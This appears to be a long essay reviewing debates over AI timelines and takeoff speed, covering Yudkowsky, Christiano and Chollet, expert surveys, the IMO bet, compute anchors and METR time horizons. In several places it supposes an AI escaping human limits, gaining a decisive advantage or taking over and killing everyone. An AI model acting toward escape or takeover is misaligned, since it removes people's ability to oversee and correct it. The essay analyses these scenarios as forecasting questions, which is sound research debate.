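A real difference between machines and people may not be an obstacle to dangerous AI. A sceptic has to explain why the dangerous ability depends on that difference. Ng didn't do this for learning efficiency, and he came even less close for consciousness, which he also mentioned. Good's argument requires a machine that designs better machines, whether or not it feels anything.

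### How long the missing part would take

Yudkowsky attacked confident claims that AGI was decades away in a 2017 essay, best known for arguing that there will be no fire alarm for AGI. He began with two people who misjudged how close they were to success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he sustained one in a reactor in Chicago.

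Yudkowsky conceded that people also say "fifty years" when a breakthrough really is fifty years off, but he argued that it feels the same to them when the breakthrough is close. "I don't see how to do it" is true decades before a breakthrough and often still true two years before. One reader compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, where you always expect 20 more rolls, even just before the last one.

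If the Wrights and Fermi could not foresee their own breakthroughs, an average researcher is in a worse position. The leading team determines when a technology arrives, and most people in the field don't know what that team knows. They also judge difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go for a computer science graduate today to be able to do in a week anything the whole neural network community could do then. The most common answer was five. A researcher who spends months getting a system to work is right that the work is hard this year, but that is weak evidence about how hard it will be later. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, when physicists could only split atoms laboriously by firing particles at them.

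Yudkowsky then described a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Machines were getting 50 to 60% right, and the panellist felt sure they would not reach 80 or 90% in two years.

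Somebody who knows what will be impossible in thirty years should be able to name many things that will be impossible in two. Yudkowsky took the panellists' silence to mean that they had not based their estimates of "decades" on any model of progress. He also cited a survey in which the median forecast was 121 years when the question asked about machines doing every occupation, but 44 years when it asked about every task.

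The panellist's Winograd prediction held for the two years he was asked about, but it would have failed over a slightly longer period. Systems reached about 70% in those two years, and in mid-2019 a team at the Allen Institute reported 90%. This suggests that experts can make useful predictions two years ahead, but it offers little support for predictions thirty years ahead.

The historical part of the essay is open to good objections. Yudkowsky picked his cases because their outcomes were surprising, and nobody remembers the engineers who said "fifty years" and were right, or who said it about something that never arrived. The Fermi case is also weaker than it looks, because he was estimating whether a chain reaction was possible at all, and giving 10% to something that then happens is not a blunder. According to a well-known story, the physicist Isidor Rabi told him at the time that 10%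 is not a remote possibility if we may die of it. Rabi's point seems a better lesson than the one about surprise, and it also applies to Kruel's respondents, whose median estimate was a 10% chance of human-level AI within about 13 years.

Two famous examples prove that experts sometimes call a technology decades away when it is near, but we can't tell from two examples how often this happens. The rate determines how much their opinion should count. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and experts call it decades away 95% of the time when it is far. If they also say so 80% of the time when it is near, hearing them say it lowers the chance only to about 8.6%, so their opinion is nearly worthless. If they say so only 20% of the time when it is near, the chance falls to 2.3%, and their opinion is strong evidence.

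AI researchers also have a long record of predicting progress too early. Herbert Simon, who helped to found AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, recalls that his colleague Kevin Warwick claimed in 1997 that robots already had the brain power of an insect and would soon have that of a cat. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. Hinton made the mistake Brooks would describe a year later, judging how well a system could do a job by how well it read images.

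In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The predictions differed little between experts and non-experts, or between new predictions and old ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala did not find support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they expect to die, in time to save them.

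There was reason to expect expertise in AI to help little in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Psychologists who study expert judgement have found that it works best where people face the same kind of problem repeatedly and learn quickly whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next morning. Someone who predicts human-level AI may make one or two predictions in a career and retire before learning the result. Even an expert who has built many neural networks therefore has almost no practice at predicting when their successors will arrive.

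The collection is also biased, because people who think AI is two centuries away seldom publish an article saying so. Armstrong and Sotala's result is therefore better evidence that experts had no special skill at predicting dates than that experts in general were too optimistic. It weakens Simon's and Ng's claims about equally. If specialists can't predict when AI will arrive, "decades" should be treated as a wide range of dates, with some probability on the early ones, though this doesn't mean that AI is near.

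### Whether there would be clear warning

A sceptic could accept all that and say that it doesn't matter, because we will see dangerous AI coming. Brooks wrote that superintelligence would not surprise us, because long before any truly evil machines there would be somewhat less clever and less hostile ones, and before those some merely annoying ones. People would have years of practice dealing with them.

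Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay replied to the idea that dangerous AI was too far off to matter. It cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three students sat together, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Each person looked calm while checking whether the others were worried, so the others seemed calm to everyone.

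Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave when an alarm sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs but no such shared signal. People would still be able to dispute what each milestone meant, because the first impressive tasks that AI masters are the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about general intelligence. Yudkowsky found DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo more worrying because it used fairly general methods, but he admitted that nobody knew whether winning at Go meant that AGI was ten years away.

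Kruel's interviews give this some independent support. He asked for a milestone that would make people expect human-level AI within five years. Levesque chose reading comprehension at the level of a ten-year-old, Tim Finin a well-designed Turing test, and Legg a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from what it saw. Hayes said there were no milestones in AI. A milestone can serve as an alarm only if people agree on it beforehand, and these people didn't. Language models now read far better than a ten-year-old, yet researchers still disagree about how close human-level AI is.

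One commenter thought alarms work for a different reason, which is that schools drill children to obey them. If so, people could agree in advance to respond to some imperfect signal and then practise doing it. In 2021 Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, made the broader criticism that a fire alarm is the wrong model for how people come to act on a danger. She argued that people often ignore real alarms, and that societies have responded to many disputed risks, such as climate change, without a single undeniable signal. Concern spreads gradually as evidence accumulates and people see others taking the danger seriously. On this view, those who worry about AI should make it easier for others to act under uncertainty, rather than assume that no one will act until an alarm sounds.

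Later events fit Grace's view of the social question better. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They signed it although no AGI existed and they did not agree on when one would. Yudkowsky had also suggested that by the time an AI's conversation really impressed researchers, it would already be an AGI. ChatGPT impressed many researchers in 2022, but few called it an AGI.

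But Grace's criticism isn't enough to support the sceptic's claim about warning. For that claim to hold, the warning has to be strong enough to change what people do and early enough for the change to matter. Brooks's annoying machines would give such a warning in a takeoff that lasts decades, but perhaps not in one that lasts a month. Brooks assumed a slow takeoff when he predicted a warning, so his prediction isn't a reason to expect a slow takeoff.

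### Whether early work is wasted

The best argument for waiting came from Legg. He told Kruel that AI safety had a chicken-and-egg problem, since it is hard to make something safe before you know what it is or how it will work. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. Pei Wang of Temple University asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had needed to prove aeroplanes were safe before building one.

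Yudkowsky answered this with a comparison borrowed from Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien spacecraft due to land in thirty years, nobody would dismiss it because thirty years is a long time. People might leave some work until later, but they would have a schedule for what to start and when. He thought that researchers who had no schedule were simply putting the matter off. He advised anyone who planned to work on safety "later" to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down their best plan, and to publish it even if it was bad. According to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), Bill Gates and Hawking were among those who similarly argued that although superintelligence might be decades away, people should consider the consequences before it was too late.

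Nilsson told Kruel that he would spend a little more on safety immediately, then much more, then vastly more as AGI approached. This plan is sensible if someone can tell when AGI is approaching, but it also depends on how long the work takes. Suppose someone in 2012 accepted the median dates from Kruel's interviews and thought that making AI safe would take fifteen years. Even if the work had started immediately, it would have finished in 2027, slightly after the median date for a 10% chance of human-level AI.

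Some of the early work proved useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, Legg among them, trained simulated agents by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which one was better. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The researchers didn't need to know what AGI would look like or believe that it was close. But much of the mathematical theory of ideal agents from that period has found little use in language models, roughly as Legg had feared. So the claim that "it's just not productive to work on that right now" was reasonable about some kinds of research, but far too general.

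### Seeing no path and having grounds to rule one out

Ng told his interviewer that he didn't see "any realistic path" from the software of 2015 to software that turns evil. This deserves to be taken seriously as a report of what a leading engineer could see, but it doesn't show that he had grounds to think there was no short path. Fermi couldn't see a path to a nuclear chain reaction in 1939 either, but he had no grounds for ruling one out, and he acknowledged this by putting the chance at 10%.

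We have good grounds for thinking that overpopulation on Mars is far off. Suppose 1,000 settlers landed tomorrow and their numbers grew by 3% a year, which is faster than in nearly every country on Earth. They would need about 230 years to reach one million. Immigration could speed this up, but it would require an enormous fleet, and we would see people building it. Every step has a known minimum time, and no laboratory discovery could eliminate most of the steps. Ng's comparison is so persuasive because we know all this about Mars, but he had no similar knowledge about AI.

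To show that there is no short path, and not just that they can't see one, a sceptic would have to name the missing parts and explain why nobody could get round them, as engineers later got round the gap in translation. They would also have to give the minimum time each part would take the best-informed team, using the tools and compute of later years. They should also say what won't happen in the near future, so that other people can find out whether the account is wrong before it matters. Tests of existing models can supply part of this, but only for the abilities they cover. Brooks made his views easier to check than most sceptics did. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and AI, and promised to score them every year until 2050.

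## The case for a gradual takeoff, 2017 to 2021

Ng and Brooks mostly set the intelligence explosion aside as too remote to discuss, but two other people in the field addressed the argument directly. In late 2017, François Chollet, who created the popular neural network library Keras, argued that an explosion could not happen. In early 2018, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, wrote that he thought one probably would, but he expected it to build up visibly over several years.

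### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

Yudkowsky went through Chollet's essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He co-founded MIRI, a research group whose full name is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Chollet argued that a brain achieves little by itself. Children who grow up without human company never learn to speak like other people, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago had nothing to read. He thought an AI would depend on its surroundings in the same way, so improving only its "brain" would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and nothing else. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a proof that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence does not exist.

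Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but argued that most of the problems it covers have no pattern to find, while the real world is full of patterns. He gave the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads by adding one to the number of heads so far and dividing by the number of flips plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 67%. On a fair coin the rule does no better than guessing, but it can learn any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73%. Humans are more general than octopuses in the same sense, and can work on the Moon even though they did not evolve to do so.

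He also agreed that any mind needs some experience. But Chollet's conclusion follows only if the amount is large enough to hold an AI back for long. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had just learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and within three days it played far better than any person. This is a good example but a favourable one, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and see at once who has won. The program could therefore play nearly five million games in those three days. Nobody has a simulator like that for most of science, so an AI scientist would often have to wait for experiments.

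Chollet's other main argument was that self-improving systems are already common and do not explode. Better robots help make better robots, and empires use what they conquer to conquer more, but eventually another part of the system becomes a bottleneck or rivals push back. Science was his closest comparison. He thought physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, partly because each generation has to study longer and specialise more narrowly.

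Yudkowsky replied that world output has grown exponentially, so self-improving systems don't always slow to linear growth. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science but blamed human bureaucracy, which he would not expect inside a single AI. He gave little evidence for this, and it is the weakest part of his reply. The number of scientists grew many times over during the twentieth century. If physics still advanced at a steady pace, each physicist was achieving much less than before, as we would expect if discoveries get harder to make. Good's argument depends on the difficulty of improving AI not growing too fast, and Chollet's example gives some reason to doubt that.

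Yudkowsky and Chollet were closer on bottlenecks than their titles suggest. Yudkowsky guessed that computers a thousand times as fast would speed up AI research at most fivefold, and that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might speed it up 50-fold. On his figures, bottlenecks would cancel 95% of the gain from faster thinking, but the field would still make 50 years of progress every year. Chollet gave good reasons to expect bottlenecks, but to show that an intelligence explosion was "impossible", he needed to show that they would cancel nearly all of the gain.

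### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano published his essay on takeoff speeds in February 2018. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% with no period at 30% in between.

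The historical record supports this prediction. AI Impacts examined estimates of past world output and found that each doubling since about 3000 BC came after one that took four times as long.

Christiano's basic case is that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be easier to build and have almost as much impact. So before there is AI that can make the economy grow by 100% a year, there should be AI that can make it grow by perhaps 50%. He put the gap at years rather than months or decades. People also have a financial reason to build the weaker version first. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train a weaker one that could still transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

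He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. Before there is an AI that is excellent at AI research, there will be a mediocre one, and people will use it. Suppose human researchers contribute one unit of progress every year, and AI's contribution doubles every year.

| Year (0 = AI contributes as much as people) | Human contribution | AI contribution | Total rate of progress | Increase by the next year |
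|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 11% |
| −2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 20% |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Progress doesn't jump at year 0, and anyone measuring it would have noticed the acceleration well before then. But Christiano didn't expect the doublings to stay a year apart, because when AI makes the whole field twice as fast, the next improvement comes sooner. He suggested that the next doubling of the field's speed might take six months and the one after that three, which is the halving curve again. This is why he expected an explosion while defending a "slow" takeoff. After world output doubled in eight years, the next three doublings might take four years, two years and one, so the economy would grow eightfold in seven years.

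The curve would be just as smooth if the table's rows were weeks rather than years, so Christiano needed a separate reason to think that AI's contribution would be doubling about once a year when it caught up with people. He argued that AI had been improving at roughly that pace and would catch up when it was about as productive as people are. He asked Yudkowsky why AI would instead overtake people at a moment when its contribution was doubling every ten seconds.

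He thought a hard takeoff very likely, however, if people were unable or unwilling to use AI for AI research for a long time and then suddenly began. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky disputed the second premise, that a slightly worse version has nearly the same impact. Fermi's reactor had almost identical precursors that produced no chain reaction. None of the Wright brothers' prototypes flew 80% as well as the aeroplane that succeeded. No currency launched a year before Bitcoin contained 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. In each case, the technology had to pass a threshold before it was useful. AI research may not have such a threshold, since a program that writes half-decent code already saves a programmer some time, but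 the examples show that the premise isn't true of technology in general.

He also thought world output was a poor measure of takeoff speed. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but trials, approval and manufacture take years. He expected regulation to hold back weaker AI in the same way, keeping growth at around 5% a year until a powerful AI suddenly killed everyone. The objection is fair even if that prediction is wrong, because AI ability could rise gradually for ten years and barely affect output. The takeoff would then count as fast under Christiano's definition.

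### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considered Yudkowsky's old comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two species share most of their genes. A similarly modest change to an AI, such as a few more ideas or several times the compute, might turn a system of little use into one that surpasses us.

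Christiano answered that evolution selected animals for leaving more descendants, which chimpanzees do well, and not for the ability to build spacecraft. The ability to do science was a side effect of changes that helped our ancestors for other reasons, and side effects of selection can change very abruptly. Evolution also favours only changes with immediate benefits, so it would not have made chimpanzees better at accumulating knowledge even if that would have helped them in the long run. AI developers do select for usefulness, so their equivalent of a chimpanzee would be nothing like a real one. Christiano thought it would probably have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

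*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises this answer, though its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, one participant replied that simple changes obviously made our ancestors much better at accumulating culture, or humans would not exist. For AI, the important question is whether human designers would overlook simple, powerful changes. Developers who spend billions looking for such changes should find most of them early, while their systems are still weak in other ways.

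Yudkowsky thought this missed the main lesson. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it added a fairly small number of genes to an ape and got an animal that could master nuclear physics. To him, this showed that a compact design can produce ability in almost every field at once, and that AI developers might come across such a design too. Christiano had explained why evolution reached it abruptly, but Yudkowsky thought he had only assumed that engineers would reach it smoothly.

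Like evolution, AI developers get some abilities they did not directly select for. They first train a language model to predict text, and they have often been surprised by what else it can do. But they also test its programming and reasoning directly and train it further on both, which evolution never did with chimpanzees. This difference makes the comparison a weaker guide to AI. The comparison still shows that a small change in design can make an enormous difference to ability, a possibility Christiano could not rule out and did not claim to.

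### How often technologies jump

Both men drew on technologies that suited them. AI Impacts tried to count discontinuities more systematically.

Researchers at AI Impacts chose a measure with a long record, such as the time needed to send a message across the Atlantic, and extended its earlier trend into the future. They measured the jump from an invention by how many more years the old trend would have taken to reach the same level. They calculated that the telegraph cable of 1858 put the speed of transatlantic messages 2,085 years ahead of its trend, and that a second cable in 1866 added a jump of 1,335 years.

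AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump of 10 to 100 years of progress moderate and one of at least 100 years large. Across 38 trends, the researchers found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Twenty trends had at least one jump, and 15 had a large one. Many of the jumps depended on how the researchers drew the earlier trend, so they also identified which were "robust", meaning a clear break with the past. Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, covers 37 trends and reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps. Another five events caused moderate robust jumps, and 48 caused less certain ones.

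AI Impacts' count of ten events in 37 trends probably overstates how common jumps are, because it mostly investigated cases that someone had suggested because they looked like jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this with a separate list of 50 technologies. Its author found 12 that seemed to have had a big jump and assumed that a third of these would survive closer investigation. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, which the author suspected was still too high.

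An 8% rate supports Christiano's view that large jumps are unusual, but it isn't low enough to dismiss the possibility of one, especially if the consequences could be catastrophic. The rate also covers jumps at any point in a technology's history. The chance of a jump just as AI reaches human level should be lower, unless that point is special, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

A jump on a graph can also matter less than its size suggests. The 1858 cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, and it failed within weeks. It counted as so many years of progress partly because ships had been getting faster so slowly. If a measure improves by 1% a year, suddenly doubling it counts as 70 years of progress. If it doubles every year, a sudden tenfold leap counts as little more than three years, and it takes a thousandfold leap to count as ten. AI has been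 improving quickly, so even a leap that overwhelmed every institution we have might not qualify as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

### Looking for a bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated whether takeoff would be gradual on a Discord server on 14 September 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises Christiano's view that investment and ability will rise continuously, and that the world will already look "pretty crazy" by the time AGI arrives. In Yudkowsky's view, AGI will arrive as an abrupt phase change.

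Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo's success at Go as a break in the trend, while Christiano attributed it to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had built the best systems. Christiano expected jumps in neglected areas, where big gains are easier to find, and smooth progress in crowded ones. He estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and thought this would reach trillions before AI became powerful enough to take over. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

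Christiano pressed Yudkowsky to make predictions in advance, because Yudkowsky kept claiming that events had surprised people like Christiano. OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes computer code. Christiano guessed that its income would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if it improved dramatically within two. His confident predictions were about what happens after an AI becomes powerful enough to escape human limits, and he said nobody would be left to check them.

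Yudkowsky and Christiano could hardly find anything to bet on. Yudkowsky listed outcomes he thought more likely under Christiano's view than his own, including the world economy doubling within four years and $10 trillion being spent on training one model. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the world was about to end.

In November they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which the best school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. Christiano wrote up the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win gold under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, and set a rule for choosing that problem because different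 things are hard for machines and for people.

In July 2025 the forecast on gold came true. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level in two 4.5-hour sessions, with no tools or internet. Google also announced a gold. Christiano had tried to clarify whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, but the result made the distinction irrelevant. The market resolved to "yes", which he confirmed.

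His forecast about the hardest problem did better. In 2024 his rule picked problem 3, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Google's systems failed problem 3, though they solved problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. In 2025 the rule picked problem 6, and neither company's system solved it.

### What the Olympiad result can settle

An AI winning gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two equally would now favour Yudkowsky two to one. If no AI had won gold, the same person would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one, because both had expected that outcome. This was only one result, whereas ten independent results like it would put the odds at about 1,000 to one in Yudkowsky's favour.

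Even a factor of two is probably too much. Christiano said neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, and one commenter suggested a factor of 1.05. Another commenter gave gold a 30% chance on little more than a hunch and did better than either of them. One can therefore predict the contest without a theory of takeoff.

Before the result, Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on slow, smooth improvement with scale. In the same post, he explained that he couldn't learn much from it about continuity in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated proof and there was hardly a trend to extend.

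The result in any one year also depends partly on luck in the problems. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest calculated that a specialised program without much general ability might have scored 35 out of 42 on the 2015 paper. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that in the actual result, Google and OpenAI solved the same five problems, which were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. Five was just enough for gold, so a slightly harder paper could have reversed the outcome of the bet with the same models.

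### The record since 2021

Progress toward powerful AI has looked more like Christiano's account. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. This describes the tools that now write most of the code at AI companies well. He also predicted enormous investment. Yudkowsky said his view more or less ruled out trillions in AI revenue, largely because regulation would prevent it. AI revenue has not reached trillions, but technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and regulation has done little to stop AI products from selling.

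But progress was faster than Christiano expected. Income of $10 million in 2021, doubling every year, would have reached $160 million in 2025. Late that year, Anthropic reported that its coding tool alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Christiano also predicted that competition would soon erode the high prices Nvidia charged for AI chips, and offered to bet that its shares would fall behind those of the chipmaker TSMC. Instead, Nvidia's profit margins rose, and by 2025 its shares had far outperformed TSMC's. His picture of takeoff relies on competitors catching up quickly, but they failed to do so in AI chips, one of the world's most valuable markets.

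It is harder to say which side the sharp jumps support. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes that the best general-purpose language models could solve two of the six problems on the 2025 American olympiad. A few months later, experimental models solved five of six at the international olympiad, a similar contest. The jump mostly disappears if we count specialised systems, since Google's had solved four of six in 2024 and finished one point short of gold. Broader measures, such as the length of task that models can complete, have also risen fairly steadily. Christiano's view allows for a leap on a test that few people have worked on, but that explanation covers fewer cases as companies spend more on every ability that anyone measures.

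This record is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it may seem, because he had ruled out so little of what happened. For the same reason, the jumps since 2021 are only modest evidence in his favor. The world economy has kept growing at about 3% a year, as both men would have expected at this stage, so nobody can yet score the doubling test. The record also cannot settle their sharpest disagreement, about what happens once AI contributes as much to AI research as people do.

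## Forecasts of the distance and how they turned out, 2016 to 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued mostly about the shape of a takeoff, while other people tried to estimate how soon one could start. They surveyed researchers, compared computers with brains, paid good forecasters for predictions, or extended a trend in what models can do. Enough of the dates in their forecasts have passed to check the methods against events.

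### Surveys of researchers

Etzioni gave his respondents four broad answers to choose from. AI Impacts asked researchers for dates and probabilities in 2016 and repeated its questions in 2022 and 2023. Some respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

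| Survey | Respondents | Even odds for every task | Years away at the time | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The forecast date for when AI could do every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the last two. Similar language models had existed since 2020, so many respondents were probably reacting more to a striking product than to new research.

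The gap between tasks and occupations that Yudkowsky had pointed out persisted in 2023. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years later than every task, although a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. AI Impacts gave each person only one of the two descriptions, so nobody had to reconcile them. Respondents also forecast later dates when they were given a year and asked for the probability than when they were given a probability and asked for the year. The "expert median" can therefore differ by decades depending on which question is quoted.

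Some of the 2016 forecasts about single tasks can now be checked. The respondents expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, and models could do so by 2023. They expected AI to match the best contestants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best human score was 90. But they also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and no robot did. Their forecasts were much too late for mathematics and somewhat too early for manual tasks, and a takeoff driven by AI research depends far more on mathematics and code than on manual tasks.

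### Comparing computers with brains

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, tried to replace intuition with a calculation. She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does. She used about 10^15 operations per second.
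2. Use biology to estimate the total compute needed to train a comparable AI with the methods of 2020.
3. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce that requirement, and how fast cheaper chips and larger budgets will raise what a developer can afford.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

Most of the uncertainty is in the second step. A person takes about 30 years, or a billion seconds, to grow up and learn a profession. At 10^15 operations per second, that comes to 10^24 operations, which was Cotra's lowest "biological anchor" before she allowed for machines learning less efficiently than children. Her highest was all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors throughout evolution, about 10^41 operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much compute training a neural network as large as a brain might take.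 Her median date was about 2050.

The bare lifetime figure has already failed as a prediction. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 20 times that much compute to train GPT-4 in 2022, and GPT-4 did not cause anything like an industrial revolution. The higher anchors remain untested.

Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute required for a transformative system every two to three years, which looks much too slow. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI later estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement by a factor of 4, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 180. The later estimate covers only language modelling, which is just part of what a transformative system would need.

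Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in 2021, arguing that the brain's energy use or computation is a poor guide to what engineers need, because they solve the problem differently. He also noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Cotra's estimate was much more careful than Moravec's, but that care does not help much if the required compute could lie anywhere in a range of 17 orders of magnitude.

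In 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She later joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In January 2026 she published forecasts for that year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* on Planned Obsolescence, she judged that her software engineering forecasts were already much too conservative.

### Paying people who forecast well

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. They expected the best score to reach nearly 13% by mid-2022 and 52% by mid-2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022, nearly three years earlier than they expected.

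The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger forecasting tournament in 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests, estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, the same event Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
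| Best score by June 2022 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Best score by June 2022 at recognizing images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, specialists 8.6% | It happened in July 2025 |

Across four AI questions in that tournament, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and specialists gave them about 25%. Knowing the field helped, but even the specialists were usually surprised. The superforecasters had built their reputations largely on politics and economics, where predicting little change usually works well.

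These results don't show that forecasters underestimate AI progress in general. Progress on altered images was slower than expected, and benchmark authors tend to choose tasks that seem hard but have clear answers, the kind on which models have since improved most. Still, when a panel's short-range forecasts were too slow, we have some reason to shorten its long-range ones, though we have no good way to calculate by how much.

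### METR's time horizon

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because models soon solve nearly everything on them. METR tried to build a scale that would last. It combined three sets of software tasks. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, these range from single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR timed skilled people on the tasks and had models attempt them too. For each model, it then fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

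A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself may finish in minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon of the original ChatGPT model at about 30 seconds, GPT-4 at 4 minutes, GPT-5 at 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours.

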